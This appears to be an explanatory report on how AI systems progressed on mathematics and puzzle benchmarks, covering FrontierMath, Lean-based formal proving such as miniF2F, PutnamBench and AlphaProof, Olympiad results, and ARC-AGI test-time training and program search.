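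The harness could make an even larger difference. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which coordinates several agents, scored 48% on Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% by itself, according to AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*. On the easier tiers, o3-mini solved 32% of the problems in OpenAI's setup but only 11% in Epoch AI's, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

More attempts with the same models would not have been enough, so later models must have been able to solve problems that these could not. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in the easier tiers in one run, and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the runs added less than the one before. A hundred further attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no correct answer. According to Epoch AI's *New record on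 FrontierMath Tier 4*, all the models Epoch AI had tested by January 2026 had together solved only 35% of the Tier 4 problems.

The companies have published little about why scores on FrontierMath rose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives neither the model's size nor an ablation. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the progress came from scale.

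Leaked answers are a less likely cause. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI couldn't see. Anthropic's Fable 5 also came close to GPT-6 Astra's score on the revised test.

The best AI systems still fall short of a perfect score on some mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per conjecture. An answer counts only if it includes a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean accepts. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of the conjectures.

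## Formal proof: learning from a checker that cannot be fooled by plausible text

Minerva's many attempts often included a correct solution, but no program could reliably pick it out. Formal proofs solve this problem because they follow the strict rules of a programming language, so software can check every step. Most AI systems that write formal proofs now use Lean, though other such languages include Isabelle, Coq and Metamath.

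### A proof that a program can check

This is a small theorem with its proof in Lean:

```
theorem small_example (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The first line states that if a and b are real numbers and a² + b² = 2, then ab is at most 1. The second line proves this with `nlinarith`, one of Lean's tactics, which are small programs that carry out routine reasoning. This tactic deals with inequalities, but without a hint it would fail here and Lean would report an error. The proof therefore supplies the fact that (a − b)² is never negative. Multiplying this out gives a² + b² ≥ 2ab, and since a² + b² is 2, ab can't be more than 1. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) gives a slightly longer version, found by a language model.

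It is still possible to cheat in Lean by using `sorry`, a placeholder for unfinished steps, or by adding new axioms, so a fair test has to forbid both. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the problem it was meant to translate.

People had written few formal proofs that a model could train on. The main collection is Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) extracted about 300,000 examples from it, each pairing an unfinished proof with the next tactic. The tactics came to about 5 million tokens, while Minerva trained on a collection of mathematical text about 7,700 times that size. Producing more examples by hand would have been slow. A trained person needed about 15 minutes to translate one miniF2F problem statement into a formal language, before any work on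 the proof.

### miniF2F: slow progress, then a jump

miniF2F, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 488 formal statements from school and undergraduate mathematics and from competitions. Half of them form the test set. A system passes a problem only if the proof checker accepts its proof, so guessing is useless.

The first results depended heavily on the tools. GPT-f, a language model with 0.7 billion weights, proved 24.6% of the test statements in Lean with one attempt each. In Metamath, which has no tactics to automate routine steps, a model of the same size with similar training proved 1.3%. A simple program that tried a fixed list of Lean tactics, without any learning, proved 18.0%. Extending its search from 8 steps to 128 solved no additional problems.

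The table combines these first results with the later scores that Hubert and colleagues list. They do not report the number of attempts for the systems from 2022 to April 2025.

| Date | System | Effort per problem | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-f | 1 attempt | 24.6% |
| 2021 | GPT-f | 8 attempts | 29.2% |
| 2022 | GPT-f, retrained on its own proofs | | 36.6% |
| 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | | 41.0% |
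| 2024 | InternLM2-Math-Plus | | 43.4% |
| April 2025 | Kimina-Prover Preview | | 80.7% |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | | 88.9% |
| November 2025 | AlphaProof | 2 minutes on one AI chip | 96.3% |
| November 2025 | AlphaProof | 500 days on one AI chip | 99.6% |

By these figures, the record rose by only 2.4 points in about two years and then by more than 37 in about one. This is weak evidence of a short plateau, because the list includes only selected results, few groups were working on the problem, and AlphaProof existed in 2024, well before its scores appeared. Some of the original problem statements were also wrong, and AlphaProof's scores are for a corrected version. Progress on miniF2F is better described as slow until 2024 than as stalled. The benchmark is now saturated, since AlphaProof's score of 99.6% leaves only one of 244 problems unsolved.

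### PutnamBench: from one problem to all of them

PutnamBench, a harder test, consists of problems from the Putnam Competition for undergraduates in North America. The maximum score in the competition is 120, and the median is usually zero, according to UT Austin's *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024). When the benchmark came out in 2024, GPT-4 solved one of 640 problems in Lean, with ten attempts at each (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024).

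That problem asks for a proof that if a and b are whole numbers greater than 1, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. GPT-4 chose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, and tactics completed the proof. Slides presenting *PutnamBench* said that progress would require "significant breakthroughs" in planning proofs, inventing intermediate lemmas and using existing libraries.

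Scores rose quickly from 2025 on. The next table draws on the developers' own reports and on two Wizwand collections of results from research papers, *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* and *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*.

| Date | System | Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4 | 10 | 1 of 640 |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 | 47 (7.1%) |
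| July 2025 | Seed-Prover, light setting | No fixed number | 201 of 657 |
| By September 2025 | Seed-Prover, medium setting | No fixed number | 331 (50.4%) |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | No fixed number | 462 (70%) |
| 19 December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | No fixed number | 580 (87.9%) |
| 22 December 2025 | Aleph Prover | No fixed number | 637 of 672 |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph Prover | No fixed number | 668 of 672 |
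| 25 August 2026 | Aleph Prover | No fixed number | 672 of 672 |

PutnamBench never had a plateau. It went from one solved problem to all but four in 18 months, after a slow start of about nine months.

The number of attempts is no longer a meaningful measure. In a discussion that Xue (2026) started on the Lean community's chat server, one participant explained that models can now run Lean themselves, read the errors and revise the proof before submitting it. Computation or cost is a better measure. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports an average of 2,538 checks with Lean and $74 per solved problem. The company first set a limit of $100 per problem, then raised it in stages for those still unsolved. The most expensive proof cost $1,469, and the whole benchmark cost about $50,000.

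Part of the remaining gap came from errors in the benchmark, since no system can prove a statement that a mistranslation has made false. Aleph Prover found that 28 formal statements, about 4% of the total, didn't match the English problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all the corrections.

Leaked proofs are unlikely to explain the high scores, because these systems also did well on new problems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that AxiomProver had proved 8 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam Competition by the time it ended on 6 December, and proved the other 4 within days. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 in nine hours, according to *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* (Zheng, 2025).

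Five systems had perfect scores on PutnamBench by 30 September 2026, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). Newer tests use harder mathematics. ProofBench, which Epoch AI tracks, has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. Research mathematics is also difficult because Mathlib still lacks many of the necessary definitions. In the discussion of Seed-Prover 1.5, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that Mathlib was only just reaching the point where he could state the main result of his 30-year-old PhD thesis.

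### How AlphaProof made its own training data

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-documented example of the method behind many of these gains. It adapts the approach of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from its own games. But every game of Go starts from the same empty board, whereas a system that proves theorems needs a large supply of statements to practise on. AlphaProof obtained them by translation, as the first step of a loop:

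1. A language model translates problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements, with many different translations of each.
2. AlphaProof picks a statement and tries either to prove or to disprove it. A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search explores the most promising ones.
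3. Lean checks the result. AlphaProof keeps the proofs and disproofs that pass and discards failed attempts.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the tactics in the successful proofs and the number of steps that were left. About 90% of this training data comes from AlphaProof's own proofs and 10% from Mathlib.

The improved network can then prove harder statements, which provide the next round of training examples.

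The translations didn't have to be accurate for AlphaProof to learn from them. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time overall, but only 33% of the time in combinatorics. A mistranslated problem is usually still either true or false, so the system tried to disprove statements as well as prove them.

Lean also helped to train the translator. Experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The translator produced new translations of problems whose correct translation was known, and AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the correct one. When it succeeded, the new translation became a training example. The training set eventually grew to about 70,000 examples.

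The loop faced the same obstacle as the games with rare rewards, because a half-finished proof earns no reward. AlphaProof's scheduler prioritized new statements and those the system proved only on some attempts. When an attempt failed, the scheduler allowed a longer search next time. The 80 million statements varied enough in difficulty that there were nearly always some the system could just barely prove.

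This took about 180,000 TPU-days of computing (a TPU-day is a day's work for one of Google's AI chips), equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 45 days. Translation used about 100,000 TPU-days, the main training loop about 80,000, and learning from Mathlib about 10. The network was small, with only about four times as many weights as GPT-f, so model size is unlikely to explain much of the improvement over 2021.

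Longer searches can't explain it either. After training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions of the same network couldn't reach that level even with far more search. The best explanation is a combination of synthetic training data, a verifier and extensive training computation. A human-made library about the size of Mathlib was enough to start the loop.

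### Practising on variants of one problem

AlphaProof repeats the loop while solving the hardest problems. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the target until it finds a proof or runs out of time. This is a form of test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights for the task it is trying to solve.

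The table shows AlphaProof's scores on 258 past Olympiad problems, without geometry, and on 189 PutnamBench problems that DeepMind had kept out of training.

| Method | Computation per problem | Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

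Training on variants solved many problems that 12 hours of search had not, but it used up to 1,000 times as much computation. Extending search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, had added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. If each further doubling had added as much, search would have reached about 56% and 53% with 500 TPU-days, close to the scores for training on variants. Gains from longer search often shrink, but Hubert and colleagues report no search of that length, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the method rather than the extra computation.

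### Systems that plan in words

Later systems relied more on reasoning in ordinary language. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 mix it with formal proof, and DeepSeek trained its model to break a theorem into smaller goals. With 671 billion weights, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was over 200 times the size of AlphaProof, but it solved only 5.3% of the Putnam problems in the table above. Goedel-Prover-V2, with only 32 billion weights, corrected its own proofs and solved 86 problems on the full PutnamBench, compared with 47 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

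ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes a complete proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports 201 solved Putnam problems at its lightest setting, and the medium setting later solved 331. Another system, Aristotle, builds proofs step by step in a tree search, guided by a model that reasons in words. According to *Aristotle* (2025), both systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, and the two designs had alternated in the lead on other benchmarks for two years. The choice between whole proofs and single steps therefore probably did not end the slow period.

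The quality of the general-purpose model seems to have mattered more. Hilbert uses such a model to reason in words and build a formal proof piece by piece. It solved 462 Putnam problems with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 88 with gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model from OpenAI. The two versions may have differed in other ways too, but the gap is large.

By late 2025, even general coding agents could write some formal proofs. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* describes giving such agents PutnamBench problems with instructions not to add axioms or change the theorem. The best setup found 213 proofs, more than any published system had found before mid-2025.

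The PutnamBench paper was partly right about what progress would require. Aleph Prover's proofs contain an average of 18 lemmas and theorems, so inventing intermediate steps was indeed important. But Aleph Prover's developer had fine-tuned it to verify software rather than to win mathematics competitions. The developers of the 2026 systems have published too few comparisons to show how much each ingredient contributed.

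### Geometry and a baseline that was too low

Olympiad geometry needed separate systems because Mathlib lacked many of the concepts needed to state the problems. In January 2024, DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 recent Olympiad problems. It pairs a deduction engine, which applies fixed geometric rules, with a language model that suggests extra points and lines to add to the diagram. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes training the language model from scratch on millions of synthetic theorems and proofs, so it needed no human proofs.

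The best earlier method, which the mathematician Wu Wenjun published in 1978 and which is known as Wu's method, was credited with 10 of the 30 problems. It places the figure in a coordinate system, turns the assumptions and the claim into polynomial equations, and checks by algebra whether the claim follows. For example, take a right triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2a, 0) and (0, 2b). The midpoint of its longest side is (a, b), and its squared distance to every corner is a² + b². The midpoint is therefore equally far from all three corners, and the proof required no geometric insight.

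Three months later, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) showed that Wu's method performed better than the comparison had suggested. It solved 15 of the problems by itself. Together with older rule-based techniques, it solved 21 on an ordinary laptop in at most five minutes per problem. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two systems together solved 27.

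AlphaGeometry's lead of 15 problems was only over the best previously published method. Trinh and colleagues had also tested a version of their system without a neural network, which chose extra points by hand-written rules and solved 18 problems. The best result without a neural network then rose from 18 to 21, which cut AlphaGeometry's lead from 7 problems to 4. Its language model contributed to the gain from 10 to 25, but most of that gain was possible without it. A benchmark can seem stuck because nobody has run the old methods properly, and the first new system tested properly on it then gets credit for progress that was already available.

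### Olympiad medals and a public bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. It tests AI systems on problems that didn't exist when they were trained.

| Year | System | Result | Kind of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 points | Formal |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 points | Ordinary language |
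| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 points | Ordinary language |
| 2025 | Aristotle | Gold-medal level | Formal |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover | Five problems, one after the deadline | Formal |
| 2026 | Huawei's Xiaoyi agent | 42 points | Unclear |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 points | Unclear |

Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) announced the 2024 result, which was one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, but each took two to three days of training on variants. Experts also had to translate the problems into formal statements. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model proposed 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 98–99% of the wrong ones on two problems, but only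 7% on the third.

A year later, systems without formal proofs had caught up. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model worked under the same conditions as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools. A checker was therefore not the only route to Olympiad gold. Its remaining advantage is certainty, which Lean can provide for thousands of attempts an hour, whereas expert judges had to read OpenAI's proofs to find out whether they were right.

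In 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, says Xiaohongshu (RedNote) was first, while Chinese news sites said Huawei was. The IMO's president confirmed Huawei's 42 points in a statement quoted in 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026). 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, reports that Huawei's system turns problems into formal representations and uses outside tools, but this doesn't establish that it wrote machine-checked proofs.

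Few people had expected gold so soon. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, disagreed about how likely an AI system was to win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano thought most people working in deep learning would give a higher estimate still. He also noted that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that investment in theorem proving had been low.

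Christiano gave only a 4% chance that AI would solve an IMO's hardest problem. He defined that as problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. The exception applied in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved, but failed on problem 3, so its most impressive proof didn't count toward his forecast.

It was also unclear whether OpenAI's result met the terms of Christiano's gold medal prediction. He had based the prediction on the IMO Grand Challenge, which required formal proofs, and OpenAI's proofs were in ordinary language. He later wrote that he hoped to settle the bet by whether an AI built before the contest could get a gold, as quoted in Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports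 that Christiano confirmed the outcome.

Yudkowsky won, but the result is only weak evidence about who is the better forecaster. Both had considered gold by 2025 unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so the outcome is one bit of evidence (log₂ 2) in his favour. If no system had won gold, the evidence in Christiano's favour would have been only about an eighth of a bit (log₂ (0.92/0.84)).

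## Abstract puzzles: adapting to each task while solving it

AlphaProof solved some of its hardest problems by first training on variants of each one. Teams working on the ARC-AGI benchmark had already begun to use this method, called test-time training, in 2023, and it helped end several years of slow progress there. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles with coloured grids. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published it in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows, so each puzzle follows a different rule. The benchmark's original name was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and its first version is now known as ARC-AGI-1.

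### The puzzles and the hidden tests

An ARC task shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as digits. This invented task is much simpler than a real one:

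```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Test
0 1 0     0 3 0      1 0 0     0 0 3      0 0 0
1 1 0  →  0 3 3      1 0 0  →  0 0 3      1 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      1 1 0
```

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right and change colour 1 to colour 3. A quarter turn clockwise with the same colour change would also fit the first demonstration, but not the second. The rows of the correct answer are therefore 0 0 0, 0 0 3 and 0 3 3. The solver gets two attempts at each test input, and every cell has to be right.

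*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the 1,000 tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Anyone can download 800 of them. Another 100 are semi-private. The organisers use these to test commercial models over the internet, so the companies' servers have received them and could leak them. The last 100 are private, and contestants submit a program that has to solve them on a computer without an internet connection. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that small children already have, such as objects and counting.

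| Date | System | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Program search by a contestant named icecuber | Private | 20% |
| 2023 | MindsAI | Private | 33% |
| November 2024 | MindsAI | Private | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3, normal budget | Semi-private | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | Preview of o3, 172 times the computation | Semi-private | 87.5% |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | Semi-private | 53% |
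| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 98.5% |

The record on the private test set rose by 13 points from the 2020 contest to the end of 2023, then by another 22.5 points during the five-month 2024 contest. ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark and its contests, lists ten results of 98.5% between June and November 2026. Because so many models get the same score, the missing 1.5 points may be due to faulty or ambiguous tasks.

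### Searching for a program

The winner in 2020 used brute-force program search, which works as follows:

1. A programmer writes a small language of grid operations, such as mirroring a grid, changing a colour or cropping to the largest object.
2. The system lists every program made of one operation, then every program made of two, and so on.
3. It runs each program on the demonstration inputs and keeps those that reproduce all the outputs.
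4. It applies the surviving programs to the test input and submits up to two different answers.

The invented task above needs two operations, mirroring and recolouring. With 50 operations to choose from, there are 2,500 two-operation programs, which a computer can check almost instantly. But there are 15.6 billion six-operation programs, so faster hardware helps very little, as in the games with rare rewards.

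Neural networks did even worse at the time. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1% in the 2020 contest, and GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks. Over the next few years, progress came mainly from better domain-specific languages for grid operations, especially one by Michael Hodel.

Yet when the organisers combined all the 2020 entries, the result was 49%, more than twice the winning score. If they counted a task as solved when any entry solved it, no real contestant could have scored 49%, because two attempts aren't enough to submit every team's answers. The result still shows that simple program search could already solve about half of the private tasks in 2020, though the solutions were spread across teams that had chosen different operations.

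### Language models that write and repair programs

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o read the demonstrations and write thousands of candidate programs in Python, a general-purpose language. His system ran them on the demonstrations, picked the most promising failures and had GPT-4o correct them. The system scored 43% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o scored 5% on that set when it had to give the answer grid directly, so search and repair added 38 points without changing the model's weights.

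The demonstrations verify programs less reliably than proof checkers verify mathematics, because a program can reproduce every demonstration and still be wrong on the test input. The quarter turn would have been such a program if the invented task had included only its first demonstration. Brute force also remained competitive. A contestant named alijs used it to reach 40% on the private set, and Chollet and colleagues found that language models had not yet decisively beaten it for a similar amount of computation. They estimated that Greenblatt's approach could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks.

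Later systems of this type needed far fewer attempts because the models were better. Jeremy Berman had a model write its rules in English and improve them over several generations, while Eric Pang's system kept a growing library of useful Python functions. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) cites ARC-AGI-1 scores of 79.6% for Berman's system and 77.1% for Pang's, which cost an estimated $2.56 per task.

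### Test-time training, step by step

MindsAI and the ARChitects, the two best teams in the 2024 contest, had their models write the answer grid directly. A single model with fixed weights did poorly at this, so they trained a slightly different version for every task. Details vary between teams, but the method has these main steps:

1. Before the contest, the developers train a language model on public ARC tasks and synthetic ones, so that it learns to read and write grids as text.
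2. For each new task, the system creates practice puzzles by hiding the output of one demonstration and treating the others as the examples. It multiplies these by rotating, mirroring or recolouring all the grids in the same way.
3. It trains the model on the practice puzzles, often adjusting only a small set of added weights to save time.
4. The adapted model writes candidate answers for the real test input.
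5. The system ranks the candidates and submits the best two.

A task with three demonstrations gives three practice puzzles. A square grid has eight orientations, counting rotations and mirror images, so the three puzzles become 24. Swapping colours then produces thousands more. Because the correct answer to every practice puzzle is known, the system can train on a new task without human help.

The ARChitects used the same orientations to rank their answers. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) explain in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that the system compares candidates by the probability the model assigns to each one across several orientations of the task. A correct answer should remain plausible when all the grids are rotated, whereas a mistake may be plausible in only one orientation.

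The ARChitects scored 53.5% and MindsAI 55.5%. According to Chollet and colleagues, no system that wrote grids directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%. That limit probably applies only to contest entries, since they also list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private set with only a direct prompt. The systems also differed in their models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting to each task. But those differences alone probably don't explain a gap of more than 40 points.

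Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI had already started using test-time training on ARC in 2023, and their team held the record of 33% at the end of that year. Chollet and colleagues also write that all the top approaches before 2024 relied on program search, which is hard to reconcile with MindsAI's use of test-time training. If test-time training contributed to the 33%, program search alone had improved even less since 2020 than the record had.

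The two approaches also tended to solve different tasks. Several teams therefore combined them, using a written program for some puzzles and a directly predicted grid for others.

### o1, o3 and long reasoning

OpenAI's o1 and o3 adapt to a task without changing their weights. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train them to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On an ARC task, they can propose a rule in their written reasoning, check it against the demonstrations and try another if it fails. A preview of o1 scored 18% on the semi-private set in September 2024, compared with 5% for GPT-4o with the same prompt.

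On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a preview of o3 had passed the contest's target of 85% with the larger of two computing budgets. The preview could not win the prize, which required an open system that ran offline on the private tasks. OpenAI had trained the preview on about three quarters of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version trained without them for comparison.

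The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored only 53% at medium effort. The preview therefore showed what OpenAI could achieve with a large budget several months before anyone could use a comparable model. A chart that connects the preview's 87.5% to the later scores of released models would show a drop in 2025, even though AI had not become less capable.

Tests of a later model show more clearly how much the extra reasoning contributes. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, scored 22.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 at low effort and 42.4% at its highest setting. The weights were identical, so the whole difference comes from test-time computation. But longer reasoning isn't always necessary. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-1 task that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep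 Think version used 138,000.

### Had progress towards general intelligence stalled?

Chollet and colleagues argued after the 2024 contest that the slow years reflected a wider stall. They said AI systems grew and memorised more between 2020 and early 2024, but their ability to handle unfamiliar tasks stayed about the same. Language models' scores on the public evaluation tasks support this view. When the models answered directly, GPT-3, from 2020, scored 0%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored only 9%.

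One rival explanation is that few people were trying. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 and the 2022 and 2023 contests offered $100,000 each, whereas the 2024 contest offered $725,000, most of it for reaching 85%. ARC Prize announced the 2024 contest on 11 June and reported a record of 39% on 21 June. Ten days is little time to develop a new method, so part of the gain probably came from work that teams had already done but had no contest for. The 40% from brute force is further evidence, since it doubled the winning score of 2020 with the same general approach.

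The input format may also have held language models back. A person sees a coloured picture, but the model receives a long string of digits. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are at least 30 digits apart in the text, so even a vertical line is hard to recognise. The ARChitects' 2025 system, which used a model designed for two-dimensional grids, performed much better than their 2024 system. But o1-preview more than tripled GPT-4o's score with the same text prompt, so models could improve considerably without a new format.

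A third possible explanation for the plateau is a shortage of examples. Deep learning normally needs many examples of a task, but ARC-AGI-1 had only 400 public training tasks, each with its own rule. Hodel wrote a program that generates unlimited new examples for those 400 rules, and other researchers released 400,000 additional synthetic tasks. The best systems of 2024 used such data, but they also needed test-time training. No model with fixed weights came close to their scores.

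Larger language models that answered immediately had made little progress on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while methods that adapted to each task made much more. The larger models' slow progress is evidence that general intelligence had stalled only if ARC-AGI-1 measures general intelligence. That is doubtful, because a tiny network that can only solve grid puzzles later scored 45% on it.

### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to over 90%

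ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but more complex rules. It has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. At least two ordinary people without training had solved each task. When its creators published their paper in May 2025, the best AI scores were near 3%.

| Date | System | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best models | Semi-private | About 3% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | Private | 24.03% |
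| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Semi-private | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Semi-private | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Semi-private | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | Private | 91.25% |

Commercial models compete separately from contest entries. They run in data centres with generous budgets, while contest entries have to solve all 240 hidden tasks within twelve hours on four modest GPUs. Scores in both groups rose from very low to above 90% in less than two years, so ARC-AGI-2 never had a plateau like its predecessor's.

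NVARC won the 2025 contest with a model of at most four billion weights. The team built on the ARChitects' test-time training and added a large amount of synthetic data. The solution cost only $0.20 per task, but every team that year scored far below 85%.

The start-up Poetiq built a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its answers. This raised the score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. In December 2025, Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* attributes the saturation of both benchmarks largely to such harnesses. The harnesses probably brought saturation forward by some months, but by mid-2026 several companies' models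 were scoring around 90% in ARC Prize's table of model results. Chollet and colleagues had expected companies to build this kind of repeated checking into their products.

### How the 2026 contest entries worked

Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not explain Chen's system.

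Methods had changed a lot since 2025. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top-ranked entries, a team of coding agents built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each agent works in its own folder, where it writes a program for the puzzle, tests it and revises it. Another component then inspects the agents' solutions and may correct their answers. The approach resembles Greenblatt's from 2024, but these agents can run their programs and decide what to try next.

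The model was far too large for the contest's GPUs. Each layer contains hundreds of subnetworks, called experts, but the model uses only a few of them for each token. Frieder removed some of the experts, stored the rest with only three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. Frieder also trained it with reinforcement learning on recordings of the agents' work. The best entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. Frieder attributes this result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any one component.

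Nguyen and Trinh tested three open models under the same contest limits and measured many of the changes separately. Their scores are for the semi-private tasks.

| Model | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 4 billion weights | As released | 28.96% |
| NVARC, 4 billion weights | More training on 1,920 real task records | 31.72% |
| NVARC, 4 billion weights | Also better use of the four GPUs | 33.06% |
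| Qwen3.8-27B | First version | 26.81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Fine-tuned, with a new solving procedure | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | With fewer experts and a tool to check programs | 56.67% |

Most of the gain for Qwen3.8-27B came from the solving procedure. The four GPUs could generate about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two. The system therefore gave every input a long first attempt before starting any second ones, and cut off reasoning that ran too long. After each answer, the model also wrote a program, which the system checked on the demonstrations. The time limit, rather than a lack of ability, had been holding the model back, since these changes brought the score to about the level that the original model had reached without a time limit (42.4%).

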